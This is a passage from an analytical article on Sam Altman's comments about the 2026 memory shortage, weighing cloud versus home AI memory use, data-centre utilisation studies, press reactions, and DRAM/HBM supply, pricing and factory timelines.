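|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21,000 GB | 170 GB | 124 times |
| Peak only 1.7 times the average | 21,000 GB | 105 GB | 200 times |
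| Peak 4.1 times the average | 21,000 GB | 225 GB | 93 times |
| Ten copies of the weights | 21,000 GB | 350 GB | 60 times |
| HBM takes three times the silicon | 21,000 GB | 510 GB | 41 times |
| The same, with a model fifty times larger | 21,000 GB | 3,450 GB | 6 times |
| PCs already have the memory | No extra | 170 GB or more | None |

A different peak changes the result less than one might expect. Extra copies of the weights matter more, and they are common. Many businesses rent a private copy of a model, and Gao and colleagues point out that these copies often contain the same weights. In a simulation based on Alibaba's records, duplicates took up as much as 70% of the memory on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models). Even a scheduling method that grouped identical models together left about half the memory duplicated. In the example, ten copies would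 have a similar effect, as 180 of the 350 GB would be duplicates.

The table assumes that HBM takes three times as much silicon as DDR5, which reduces the saving from 124 times to about 41. Three is a round number, because the actual ratio varies between generations of memory.

Cloud customers also tend to use much larger models than they could run at home. A model fifty times larger would have 1,000 GB of weights, and the saving would fall to about six times. Its conversations would probably need more memory too, which the table doesn't include. But the larger model should give better answers, so the comparison is no longer between equivalent services. The saving is also this small because only 1,000 people share the large model. If 10,000 people shared it, with at most 1,500 using it at once, the saving would rise to 28 times, provided that the processors could serve that many from one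 copy.

The most important assumption is that people buy the home memory to run AI. Someone who bought a 32 GB PC for gaming or video editing can load a 20 GB model when the memory is free, and still have 12 GB left for a browser and other programs. That person needs no extra memory to use AI at home, while the data centre has to buy some to serve them.

Which option uses less silicon then depends on how many people need extra memory. Counting HBM at three times the silicon of DDR5 per gigabyte, the shared service in the example uses as much silicon as 510 GB of DDR5, enough to give 24 people 21 GB each. Sharing therefore saves silicon if more than 24 of the 1,000 people would buy that much memory specially for AI, while running the model at home saves silicon if fewer would. For the fifty-times-larger model, the threshold is about 164 people. Altman's argument is therefore strong against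 building new PCs for AI but weak against running AI on the PCs people already have.

### How full data centres really are

Published utilisation figures are far below the "100% of the time" that Altman called optimal, but they are easy to misread because "utilisation" has several meanings here too.

Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, written for the data-centre research group Uptime Institute, distinguishes three measures of GPU utilisation. The first is the share of time a server spends doing useful work, which is about 80% for GPU servers that train models. The second is the share of a GPU's processing units that are active. Most monitoring software reports this measure, which can reach 100% even when the chip is only moving data around. The third and most demanding measure compares the work a model gets done with the chip's theoretical maximum. Even well-optimised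 models reach only 35% to 45% while the servers are running, or 28% to 36% over time after multiplying by the 80%.

Smolaks expects utilisation to be lower for inference than for training, because an operator can plan a training run but cannot control when people ask questions. He also calls Nvidia's claim that its systems continuously run at or near peak utilisation "at best, a half-truth".

All three measures describe processors, but Altman's claim was about memory, for which several studies give figures. In *FlexPipe*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of GPU use at Alibaba, in one cluster that ran only inference and another that also trained models. Gao and colleagues looked at the average single model in an Alibaba service that adds and removes capacity as demand changes. *Harvest* (2026) cites a figure from the production systems of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *ROSE*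 (2026) replayed a day of real requests to a small model on eight GPUs. *MemExchange* (2026) collects earlier findings from Alibaba and Google on the ordinary memory in servers.

| Study | System | Memory utilisation | Processor utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Alibaba, inference only, 468 GPUs | 43.5% | 16.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Alibaba, training and inference, 1,175 GPUs | 50.9% | 23.7% |
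| Gao and colleagues | Alibaba, average single model | About 50% | About 20% at peak |
| *Harvest* | ByteDance | 42%, or 48% with more sharing | Not given |
| *ROSE* | Replay of one day on eight GPUs | 14.3% | 18.9% |
| *MemExchange* | Ordinary servers, Alibaba | 42% to 65% | Not given |
| *MemExchange* | Ordinary servers, Google Cloud | Below 60% | Not given |

Most of the memory figures lie between 40% and 65%. If home use is 5%, data-centre memory would be about 8 to 13 times as busy, rather than the 20 times that Altman's "100%" implies. Even this range somewhat overstates the data centre's advantage, because a loaded model occupies memory whether or not anyone is using it. The much lower processor figures suggest that many of these models were idle.

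An average can also hide large differences between machines. In Alibaba's inference cluster, median GPU memory utilisation was under 29%, while the top 5% of readings were above 99%.

Sharing can save a lot of memory even when average utilisation is low. In the worked example, the shared memory was only 41% full on average, close to what Lin and colleagues measured, but 1,000 separate PCs would have needed 124 times as much memory.

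#### Why the memory stands empty

Operators keep memory free mostly because demand changes faster than they can add capacity. *MOLT* describes a 24-billion-parameter model whose conversations' memory needs ranged from 3.9 to 14.8 GiB in under four minutes. Their memory use could more than triple in ten seconds, while loading another copy of the model takes minutes. Lin and colleagues found that operators kept about 75% of their past peak GPU capacity on all the time, partly because another customer would take any GPU they released.

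Operators also have to add GPU memory one whole GPU at a time. *MOLT* reports that under heavier load, the conversations needed 51 GiB, but one GPU had room for only 25 GiB beside the weights. The operator had to use two GPUs, which together had room for 87 GiB.

Memory in ordinary servers can also be stranded, meaning that nobody can rent it because customers have taken all of the server's processor cores. This matters to PC owners because servers use DDR5 too. Reidys and colleagues followed more than a million virtual machines (rented slices of a server) on Azure for two weeks in May 2024, and estimated that 18% of the memory was stranded. *Aquifer* (2026) cites other studies that put the figure at 25% to 35% for Azure and an average of 45% for Alibaba. The studies used different methods, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Azure improved.

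Rarely used models make even poorer use of memory. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of requests to 89 models at Alibaba and found that the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours observed. That is about as idle as Altman supposed a home PC to be. But the records also support his argument, because the models were busy at different times, so their combined demand was smoother. Several models can share a GPU if the operator can switch between them quickly.

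Switching GPUs between models is harder than you would expect from the averages. *ModelLess* (2026) simulated releasing GPUs from rarely used models after 60 seconds without a request, which freed 47.8% of the GPU time. But half of the free periods lasted 62 seconds or less, which left little time to load another model before the owner needed the GPU back. Most of the free time came from periods longer than an hour, which are much easier to use.

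#### How operators fill the gaps

A data centre can fill its idle hours with other people's work, which a home PC normally cannot. In *Valve*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,054 GPUs at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their system runs jobs that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents, and pauses them within a thousandth of a second when a user's request arrives. The extra jobs ran for an average of 34.6% of the time and did as much work as 2,170 additional GPUs would have. Users waited less than 5% longer for an answer to begin.

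That is good evidence for pooling, but it also means more than a quarter of the cluster's capacity had been available for extra work. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that average use is never close to 100%. Some capacity is always left over because jobs do not fit the machines exactly, and customers rarely use everything they have reserved.

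Some systems are busier. *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026) reports average GPU utilisation of 64% in production, though this figure measures processor use, not memory use. A company like OpenAI, with enormous demand for a few models, may do better than a cloud that hosts many rarely used ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Smolaks notes, many operators treat utilisation figures as proprietary.

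A much lower figure favours Altman's critics. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* reports that GPU utilisation averaged 5% across 23,000 clusters, according to Cast AI, a company that automates cloud management. TechBriefly's *ai gpu utilization plummets to 5 amid rising costs* (2026) adds that the same Cast AI report put memory utilisation at 20%, down from 23% a year earlier.

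The match with Altman's 5% is a coincidence, since one figure is for processors in companies' cloud systems and the other is for memory in people's homes. Cast AI also has a commercial interest in finding waste. Its 20% figure for memory is more relevant, and suggests that a business with a poorly managed cloud system may use memory no better than someone whose home PC is on for eight hours a day.

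### What utilisation leaves out

Utilisation measures how busy a chip is, which is a poor guide to the value of its work. A data centre that produces spam all night has higher utilisation than a laptop used for two hours to write a thesis. Unused memory in a PC has some value too, because it lets the owner open a large project without closing other programs. Cloud operators pay for spare capacity for much the same reason.

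A comparison in gigabytes also leaves out the privacy and offline use that local inference allows. Privacy matters most to someone asking about an illness or working with confidential files. Owners also keep control of a local model, because a company cannot withdraw it, change how it behaves or raise its price once it is on their disk.

Businesses give up efficiency for similar reasons even inside the cloud. Gao and colleagues write that many companies rent private copies of models instead of using a public service, so that they can customise them and get guaranteed performance. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, these copies are a large source of duplicated memory. If companies find the extra memory worth paying for, home users may reasonably think so too.

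Memory already in people's PCs will not move to a data centre, so Altman's argument is relevant only to how manufacturers should divide their future output and whether people should buy a new PC mainly for AI.

Altman conceded to Semafor that efficiency might not be the deciding factor, but he did not say how much efficiency he would give up so that people could run AI at home.

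## What was his answer to the shortage, and how did outlets judge it?

Altman answered that the world should make more memory. He did not say who should pay for it, how soon it should come or whether OpenAI would buy less in the meantime. He said he had argued for this "for a long time". That is true of chips in general, but his public record on memory goes back only about a year. Most outlets criticised his motives or his consistency. TechRadar and the Hungarian site PCWPlus also doubted the answer itself.

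### What he proposed

Altman made his proposal in one sentence of the post explaining his new name, where he wrote that he had been arguing "for the world to ramp up memory production". The sentence does not name any company or government that should do so.

In his other post that night, Altman wrote "I want you to have so much RAM" and added a suggestion that translates back from 新智元's Chinese version as "let's make more of it". It remains unclear who "we" are. 新智元 places this post before the rename, while خبرني reports it after the explanation. Users then attached a Community Note, X's system for adding context to posts, that quoted his "quite terrible" remark in full. 新智元 reports that the mockery increased.

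Altman had given his reasons on the podcast. By 新智元's account, he said memory manufacturers had spent decades putting $20 billion into a factory and getting $19 billion back, and that every surviving company had come close to bankruptcy. AI had now brought them enormous demand, and he predicted that each was "going to make like $100 billion of free cash flow in a year", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more RAM*. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and investment. Yet manufacturers were still afraid to expand, which Altman called a failure of the "invisible hand", the idea that high prices lead producers to supply what people want.

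The obstacle in this explanation is real, and it may also keep a call for more production from achieving much. The $100 billion depends on high prices, which new factories would bring down. A manufacturer that remembers the $19 billion years could reasonably prefer to sell a limited amount at today's prices.

### What he left out

Altman's biggest omission was who would pay. If a manufacturer builds a factory and demand then falls, the manufacturer bears the loss. A customer can take on some of that risk by paying in advance or signing a contract to buy a fixed amount for several years. Altman offered neither in his posts. The letters of intent that OpenAI signed with Samsung and SK Hynix could still lead to such contracts.

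He gave no date either, which matters to PC buyers because manufacturers have already promised much of their future output to other customers. Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, TechRadar reports, and SK Hynix has commitments for nearly all its DRAM and HBM through 2029.

Altman also did not say how manufacturers should divide their output between HBM and DDR5. More HBM would help OpenAI but could make DDR5 even scarcer. His wish for people to be able to put as much memory as they want in their computers implies making more DDR5 too.

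Altman did not offer to reduce OpenAI's own memory purchases, the factor most directly under his control, and the company had little room to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT subscription because demand for its Astra model had outgrown its capacity. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company was "pulling all the levers possible to sustain the demand", according to a Fortune report that TechRadar cites. OpenAI was turning away paying customers for lack of hardware, so it was unlikely to give up memory to make PCs cheaper.

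Altman's post gave readers no idea when memory would become affordable. It would be unfair to expect an investment plan in something he wrote within three minutes, in the middle of a joke, but he offered the post as evidence that people had misjudged him.

### Had he argued for it "for a long time"?

The table separates what is on the public record from what journalists reported or inferred.

| Date | What happened | About memory? | Evidence |
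|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Talks with investors about new chip factories | Chips in general | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| February 2024 | Altman writes on X that the world needs more chip factories | Chips in general | His own post |
| October 2025 | Letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix | Yes | Announced by OpenAI |
| 29 October 2026 | Altman complains that memory manufacturers are too cautious | Yes | Podcast recording |
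| Weekend of 31 October 2026 | Meetings with Samsung and SK in South Korea | Unconfirmed | Meetings reported, memory talks inferred |

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's chipmaking capacity that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Under the reported plan, OpenAI and its partners would raise the money, existing chipmakers would run the factories and OpenAI would be a large customer. Unlike his 2026 posts, the plan suggested who would pay. Altman did not confirm the figure at the time, but he wrote on X that the world needed more "fab capacity" (chip factories), energy and data centres than people were planning to build.

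The letters of intent are the best evidence that he had pushed for more memory in particular. In October 2025, OpenAI presented them as part of a plan for Samsung and SK Hynix to make more advanced memory chips. So Altman had publicly backed higher memory output for 13 months before the "Ram Altman" posts, and higher chip output for two years and nine months. He may also have lobbied manufacturers in private, which would leave little public trace.

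The same letters are also the best evidence for his critics, because the extra memory was for OpenAI. In the heading above its discussion of them, 新智元 says that AI has locked away 40% of the world's memory while ordinary people pay the high prices. That overstates what the letters established. Still, in 2025 Altman wanted manufacturers to make more memory for his own company's data centres, which is different from wanting the world to have "tons" of it.

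Days before he wrote the posts, Altman met people in South Korea who could act on his argument. TechRadar reports that he met about 50 senior Samsung executives, including Jun Young-hyun, who runs its chip business. He then had lunch with Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, and senior executives from SK Hynix. Four OpenAI executives accompanied him, including Richard Ho, its vice president of hardware.

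Samsung described its session as a seminar on how AI will change management, while Bloomberg saw an effort to deepen cooperation on memory chips. Altman reportedly spoke to the executives about using AI well, and he handed out $230 keypads for controlling OpenAI's coding agent. Neither company announced a new supply agreement. TechRadar cites a Korea Herald analysis that found neither side had confirmed discussing prices or investment. Hardware probably came up, since Ho was there, but the trip doesn't prove that Altman asked anyone to build more factories.

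### Criticism of his motives

新智元 made the most developed case against Altman's motives, comparing him to a player who also wants to referee. This is a good criticism of his October remark but a much weaker one of his call for more production. A large buyer wants more supply and lower prices, and so do people building PCs. On production, Altman's interests conflict mainly with those of the manufacturers, who would be left with the factories if demand fell.

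The same article also contains the clearest defence of Altman. 新智元 wrote that his reasoning about the cloud "holds up", because many people can share one loaded model, and said his real complaint was about memory manufacturers. But it also considered the public's anger reasonable. Its defence covered his argument about sharing memory and did not address whether his call for more production would work.

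PCWPlus' *Sam Altman végre megszólalt, miután mindenkit kiborított a RAM-okkal kapcsolatos megjegyzésével* was harsher. József Ledneczki responded to Altman's complaint about context by writing that the head of the world's largest AI company, which profits from squeezing the hardware market dry, was frustrated that people were angry with him. That is a fair description of how the complaint sounded to someone who could not afford memory, but it does not answer the complaint, because the company's profits have no bearing on whether Altman was misquoted.

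Two of the most critical articles came out before Altman replied, so neither could judge his answer. Duncan Robertson of GamesRadar+ wrote on 2 November that the remark showed how out of touch AI companies were with their effect on consumers. He also wrote that Altman was asking for more memory to train AI models, when Altman had been talking about running them. Moore's TechRadar article the next day sided with Musk.

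### Criticism of his consistency

PCWPlus joked that the world had taken a big turn, although Altman would say he had always wanted people to have as much RAM as they liked. TechRadar similarly wrote that he "backpedals," and Bentley described him as "seeming to say the opposite."

By 17 November, GamesRadar+ had three sets of remarks to compare. Austin Wood noticed that Altman defended the "true part" of his original comment by repeating and expanding the argument that had started the row. Wood accurately summed up the new position as wanting everyone to be able to buy a lot of RAM "even if it is suboptimal".

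These criticisms apply to what Altman said about memory in people's homes, but not to his position on production, since he had called for increasing it on the podcast and on X.

Some coverage of his return to the subject contained little criticism. 新浪网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼重申：我真希望所有人都能有大量内存，自己在家折腾硬件很棒* (2026), a Chinese report that places the remarks at a Semafor summit, led with his wish for everyone to have plenty of memory and his praise for tinkering at home. Its summary also left out that he had corrected himself, which makes him seem to think everyone should simply buy a lot of RAM. Because kits cost several times their old price, this made him sound more careless than he had been.

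### Doubts about whether it would work

Alex Blake's TechRadar article of 5 November has the bluntest verdict. Its headline describes Altman's "RAM crisis solution" as "unconvincing", and its subheading raises the question of whether he was clarifying his comments "or just trying to save face". These are separate criticisms, because someone can propose a workable solution purely to save face.

Blake also explained the shortage differently. He wrote that there wasn't enough memory for "all the data centers his company wants to build", which attributes the shortage to OpenAI's ambitions, whereas Altman attributed it to the manufacturers' caution. Readers who agree with Blake will find it odd that Altman's solution requires nothing of OpenAI, but those who agree with Altman will think it obvious that factories have to come first. Both explanations can be right, since a shortage only means that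 demand exceeds supply at a price people are willing to pay.

The order books that TechRadar described a day later give some support to each side. Kim Ki-tae, who heads HBM sales at SK Hynix, told analysts that customers wanted "more than twice the volume we can supply". Demand that high is a strong reason to make more memory, as Altman wanted. But it also means that SK Hynix could double its HBM output and still have unfilled orders and no reason to move wafers to DDR5 for PCs. Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the true gap may be smaller.

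Another TechRadar article from early November, *'Is Sam Altman going to break into my house and steal my RAM?'*, answered "no" but warned that the memory crisis could get much worse. One version of its headline said prices could stay high until 2030. 新智元 also did not think the joke settled the matter, writing that the world's memory shortage would not pass as easily as a meme.

Ledneczki wrote in PCWPlus that Altman claimed to have long fought for more memory production, but that there was no tangible result yet. Price and shipment figures support this criticism. 新智元 cites a JPMorgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen by more than 400% between early 2024 and the end of 2026, almost exactly the period of Altman's public campaign for more chips. DRAM shipments had barely grown in the past year.

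But Ledneczki's point is limited evidence against Altman's claim, because Altman said he had argued for more production, not that he had achieved it, and new factories take years to build. The point is stronger as a reply to anyone who found the post reassuring, because Altman had already spent at least a year asking for more memory, with the backing of one of the industry's largest customers, and PC owners were paying more than ever.

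## Could more memory production end the shortage, and when?

More production should eventually end the shortage, but it probably won't help PC buyers much before 2028. Factories opening in 2027 will need several more months to reach useful volumes, and manufacturers have already promised most of that year's output to large customers. Prices may stop rising in the second half of 2027. A drop in AI companies' demand could lower prices sooner, but fear of such a drop also makes manufacturers reluctant to build more factories.

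### How much memory AI companies want

Industry estimates from early 2026 put data centres' share of that year's memory output between just over half and about 70%. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, forecasts that memory will make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Those percentages include both DRAM and NAND flash, which stores files in solid-state drives.

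TrendForce also expected the companies' total capital spending to grow by half in 2027. For every $100 they invest in 2026, spending on memory would more than double from $47 to $102 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Much of the extra money for memory would pay for higher prices rather than more chips.

Manufacturers cannot fill their current orders. Kota Nosaka, who runs Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were getting about half the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026).

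As with SK Hynix's HBM orders, some customers may be asking for more than they need. DoNews' *DRAM供给持续紧张，NAND将于2027下半年趋宽松* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TrendForce forecast, puts the 2026 gap between DRAM supply and demand at only 1% to 2%. The two figures can both be right, because high prices have already driven away many people who would have bought memory at the old price.

In the last quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders of server DRAM for 2027, but North American companies quickly took the supply they gave up, according to TrendForce research reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (Kwon, 2026). If most orders had been padding rather than real demand, the cuts would have left manufacturers with unsold chips.

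#### OpenAI's part

If the 900,000 wafers a month in OpenAI's letters of intent were 40% of world output, the world was making about 2.25 million a month. Samsung and SK Hynix, with their 70% share, would have been making roughly 1.6 million. OpenAI's maximum would have taken 57% of their combined production, which is hard to believe when they also had to supply Nvidia, other cloud companies and phone makers.

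The figure makes more sense as a target for expanded production, which is how OpenAI presented it in October 2025. If all 900,000 wafers came from new capacity, world output would rise to 3.15 million, and OpenAI's share would be 29%. That is still a very large share for one customer, but it would not reduce the supply for anyone else.

The letters were not purchases, and outsiders can't easily count what OpenAI has bought since then. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so a lot of its memory comes inside servers and processors that other companies have bought.

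The letters may still have pushed prices up before OpenAI received any wafers. Other large buyers who read that one customer might want 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early. But the letters cannot have started the surge, because retail prices were already climbing in September 2025.

### Why HBM makes DDR5 scarcer

In 2024, Micron estimated that a wafer yields about three times as many gigabytes of DDR5 as of the HBM it was then selling, and it expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4.

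Part of the difference is that each chip in an HBM stack needs room for thousands of connections that pass through the silicon to the chips above and below it, and for the extra circuits that move data over them. That leaves less of the wafer for storing bits.

Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), the company's HBM4 product holds 36 GB in a stack of 12 chips. If each chip has a 99% chance of being stacked without a fault, the chance of stacking all 12 without a fault is 0.99^12, or 89%. At 98% per chip, it falls to 78%.

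For example, a factory that makes 100 wafers might get either 3,000 GB of DDR5 or 1,000 GB of HBM from each. These are round numbers that keep the three-to-one ratio.

| Use of the wafers | DDR5 | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for DDR5 | 300,000 GB | None | 300,000 GB |
| 80 for DDR5, 20 for HBM | 240,000 GB | 20,000 GB | 260,000 GB |
| 80 for DDR5, 30 for HBM (after expansion) | 240,000 GB | 30,000 GB | 270,000 GB |

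Moving a fifth of the wafers to HBM cuts the total by 13% and the supply of DDR5 by 20%. In the last row, the factory has grown by 10%, but all the new wafers go to HBM, so PC buyers get nothing from the expansion. TrendForce forecast in July that HBM would keep taking factory capacity from other DRAM in 2027, according to *集邦咨询：2027年存储器市场走势分化*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

### Why manufacturers hold back

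In Altman's example, a $20 billion factory earns back $19 billion. The loss is effectively more than $1 billion because the money comes back slowly. If the $19 billion arrives evenly over ten years and investors could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, it is worth only about $12.7 billion on the day the company spends the $20 billion.

The example is half right as history. DRAM makers do go bankrupt, as Germany's Qimonda did in 2009 and Japan's Elpida did in 2012, before Micron bought it. But the survivors have also had very good years. Micron earned about $14 billion in its 2018 financial year and lost nearly $6 billion in 2023. Manufacturers have reason to remember both the profits and the losses, since prices tend to collapse just as the factories they approved during a boom begin production.

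#### What they earn now

Altman's prediction that each manufacturer would make about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year holds up well for Micron, the smallest of the big three. In June 2026 Micron forecast quarterly revenue of $50 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) of about 86%. Subtracting $1.86 billion of other operating costs gives an operating profit of about $41 billion.

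The quarter seems to have gone even better. Morales (2026), in *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*, reports a gross margin of 86.25% and a quarterly profit of over $53 billion, though it is unclear from the headline whether that profit is gross or net.

Four quarters at the forecast rate would bring in about $165 billion, and Micron plans to invest a modest part of that. In March it expected to invest more than $25 billion in the financial year to August 2026 and to raise that by over $10 billion the year after, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). After 15% tax and $35 billion of investment, Micron would have about $105 billion left.

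The shortage has also raised profits in parts of Micron that do not depend on AI data centres. In the spring quarter of 2026, its division for cars and embedded devices had four times the revenue of a year earlier, and the division's gross margin had risen from 26% to 79%.

Altman was right that manufacturers could afford to build more. He was less fair in suggesting that they were too timid to do so, since Micron was raising its investment by at least 40% in a year. Factors other than money also slow expansion, including construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers, according to the investment site moomoo's summary of Micron's June earnings call.

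#### What one more factory does to profits

A manufacturer with an 86% margin has a lot to lose from lower prices. If it sells 100 units at $10 each, and each costs $1.40 to make, its profit is $860. If it sells 110 units instead, it makes the same profit at a price of about $9.22. A price drop of about 8% therefore cancels the gain from 10% more output, even before counting the cost of the factory.

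If only one of the three big manufacturers expands, world supply grows by much less than 10% and the price may hold, but if all three expand, the price will probably fall. Each would like the others to stay cautious. A small shortfall in supply more than quadrupled the price, so a small surplus could presumably cause a similarly steep drop.

Investors also worry about oversupply. Bloomberg reported that Micron's spending plans, which exceeded analysts' estimates, overshadowed a generally upbeat forecast. In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that a rally in memory companies' shares stalled in July as investors wondered whether spending on AI data centres would end in oversupply.

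NAND flash shows that the fear is reasonable. TrendForce expects manufacturers to make 25% to 30% more NAND in 2027, Kwon reports, while PC and phone makers cut back and Chinese cloud companies order fewer drives. North American buyers have not made up for those cuts as they did with DRAM. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices, which manufacturers charge large customers, to slip by up to 5% in the first quarter and fall across all product types from the second. This is good evidence for Altman's basic claim that more production brings prices down, and it also shows that a shortage can quickly turn into a surplus.

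#### Contracts that share the risk

Large customers have begun to take on some of the risk. Micron sells much of its future output under "take-or-pay" contracts, in which the customer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it still wants the chips. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that the company had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output by the end of September 2026. In June, Micron announced $100 billion of long-term customer deals, according to *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026). A month later, Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung* that Samsung was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements.

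There is some sign that these contracts work, because when the Chinese cloud companies cut their DRAM orders for 2027, they did not cut the amounts covered by long-term agreements. A manufacturer with such contracts can build with less fear of running out of orders, which makes them a more practical answer to the "invisible hand" problem than a public appeal for more memory. But PC buyers cannot get memory that is under contract to a data centre, so these agreements may make the shortage worse for them until the new factories open.

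### From a decision to a memory kit

A memory factory takes years to build because its main room has to be almost free of dust and vibration, and its machines are scarce and slow to install. The times below are rough industry ranges.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | The company finds land, power and water and gets permission to build | Up to a year, or none on a prepared site |
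| Construction | Builders put up the shell and the cleanroom | 18 to 24 months |
| Equipment | Engineers install and adjust the machines | 6 to 12 months |
| Ramp-up | The factory starts with few wafers and many faults, then improves | 6 to 12 months |

A new memory factory takes two and a half to five years to go from approval to volume production. A factory approved the week of Altman's November 2026 posts would reach that stage between spring 2029 and late 2031. Even one approved in October 2025, on the day of OpenAI's letters, would have been unlikely to reach it before spring 2028.

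Companies usually announce when a factory will open or produce its first wafer, so the ramp-up that follows is easy to overlook. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts that output becomes more meaningful only "a few quarters after initial output". Each wafer also takes about three months to go through hundreds of steps in the factory, and the chips then need testing and packaging.

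The next table lists the main projects. The Hiroshima date comes from EconoTimes' November report. The companies had announced the other dates by January 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Manufacturer | Project | Announced date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X factory in Cheongju, South Korea | First wafers for HBM in February 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First factory in Yongin, South Korea | Opening in February 2027 |
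| Micron | First new factory in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, bought from the chipmaker PSMC | Meaningful output in the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung | P5 factory in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Operating in 2028 |
| Micron | New factory in Hiroshima, Japan | Equipment arrives in the second half of 2028 |
| Micron | Second new factory in Idaho | Operating by the end of 2028 |
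| Micron | First factory in New York state | Output from 2030 |

TrendForce expects new DRAM capacity to cluster in the second half of 2027, with effective output in 2028, according to DoNews' summary. Micron executives likewise said that meaningful new supply might not arrive until 2028, according to Liang (2026), in *Micron*. If the Hiroshima factory's equipment arrives in the second half of 2028, volume production there should begin between the second half of 2029 and the second half of 2030, given the usual installation and ramp-up times.

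The quickest way to add a factory is to buy one that already has a cleanroom, as in the Tongluo purchase. This skips the two longest steps, but the number of suitable buildings for sale is limited.

The timing is harder to predict for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. At the end of 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, by selling shares in Shanghai, mainly to upgrade its production lines and pay for research. Upgrading a line can add output sooner than building a factory. But the sum is about a sixth of what Micron planned to invest in a single year, and US export controls restrict the advanced machines that Chinese chipmakers can buy. CXMT matters to PC buyers mostly because it makes much less HBM than its rivals, so a larger share of any extra output should be ordinary DRAM.

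### What the forecasters expect

Predictions for the end of the shortage differ by several years. Chen Li-bai, chairman of the Taiwanese memory-kit maker Adata, warned that it could last past 2030 (Lilly, 2026, *Adata Chairman Warns Memory Crisis Is Way Worse Than You Think*). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

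The best-known optimist is Jason Chen, chief executive of the PC maker Acer, who said it was "impossible" for the shortage to last until 2030 (TechRadar, *'It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030'*). He also said that only high-end DDR5 was still in short supply and that PC prices would keep rising before starting to fall in the second half of 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*).

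| Forecaster | Business | Date, 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adata's chairman | Memory kits | July | Shortage could last past 2030 |
| Samsung | Memory chips | July | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 |
| Sigmaintell | Research | September | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, market may shrink in 2029 |
| Acer's chief executive | PCs | September | PC prices turn in the second half of 2027, no shortage by 2030 |
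| Micron's chief executive | Memory chips | Around 1 October | Much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, no date for balance |
| TrendForce | Research | November | DRAM short through 2027, prices perhaps flat in the second half |

Most of these forecasters gain if people believe them. A manufacturer negotiating contracts for 2028 does better when its customers expect a shortage that year. Acer's chief executive made this accusation, saying that memory suppliers wanted to keep their high margins for as long as possible, according to Morales (2026), in *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*. TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027* describes these suppliers as Acer's rivals, but Acer buys memory chips and does not make them, so it would like its suppliers to think that their power over prices is about to end.

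Acer and Micron disagree mainly about 2027. Acer's chief executive expected cheaper Chinese memory to arrive that year, whereas Micron's Mehrotra expected conditions to get worse. Mehrotra also said Micron did "not have line of sight" to when supply and demand would balance, which is not a prediction that the shortage will last until 2030. If it ended in 2029, both men would have been right about what they were sure of.

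Evidence from the two months after Acer's forecast favours Micron. The Crucial kit described earlier, which runs at a standard speed, reached its record price in late October. Prices of ordinary kits like this should have started to ease if only high-end DDR5 had been scarce in September. TrendForce expected contract prices of conventional DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, Swain reports. But the rises are getting smaller, which gives some support to Acer's forecast for late 2027.

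TrendForce, which has the least obvious stake in the answer, lowered its revenue forecast for 2027 in November because of the Chinese order cuts. EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) reports a similar revision by a Chinese broker, which still thought DRAM would hold up better than NAND.

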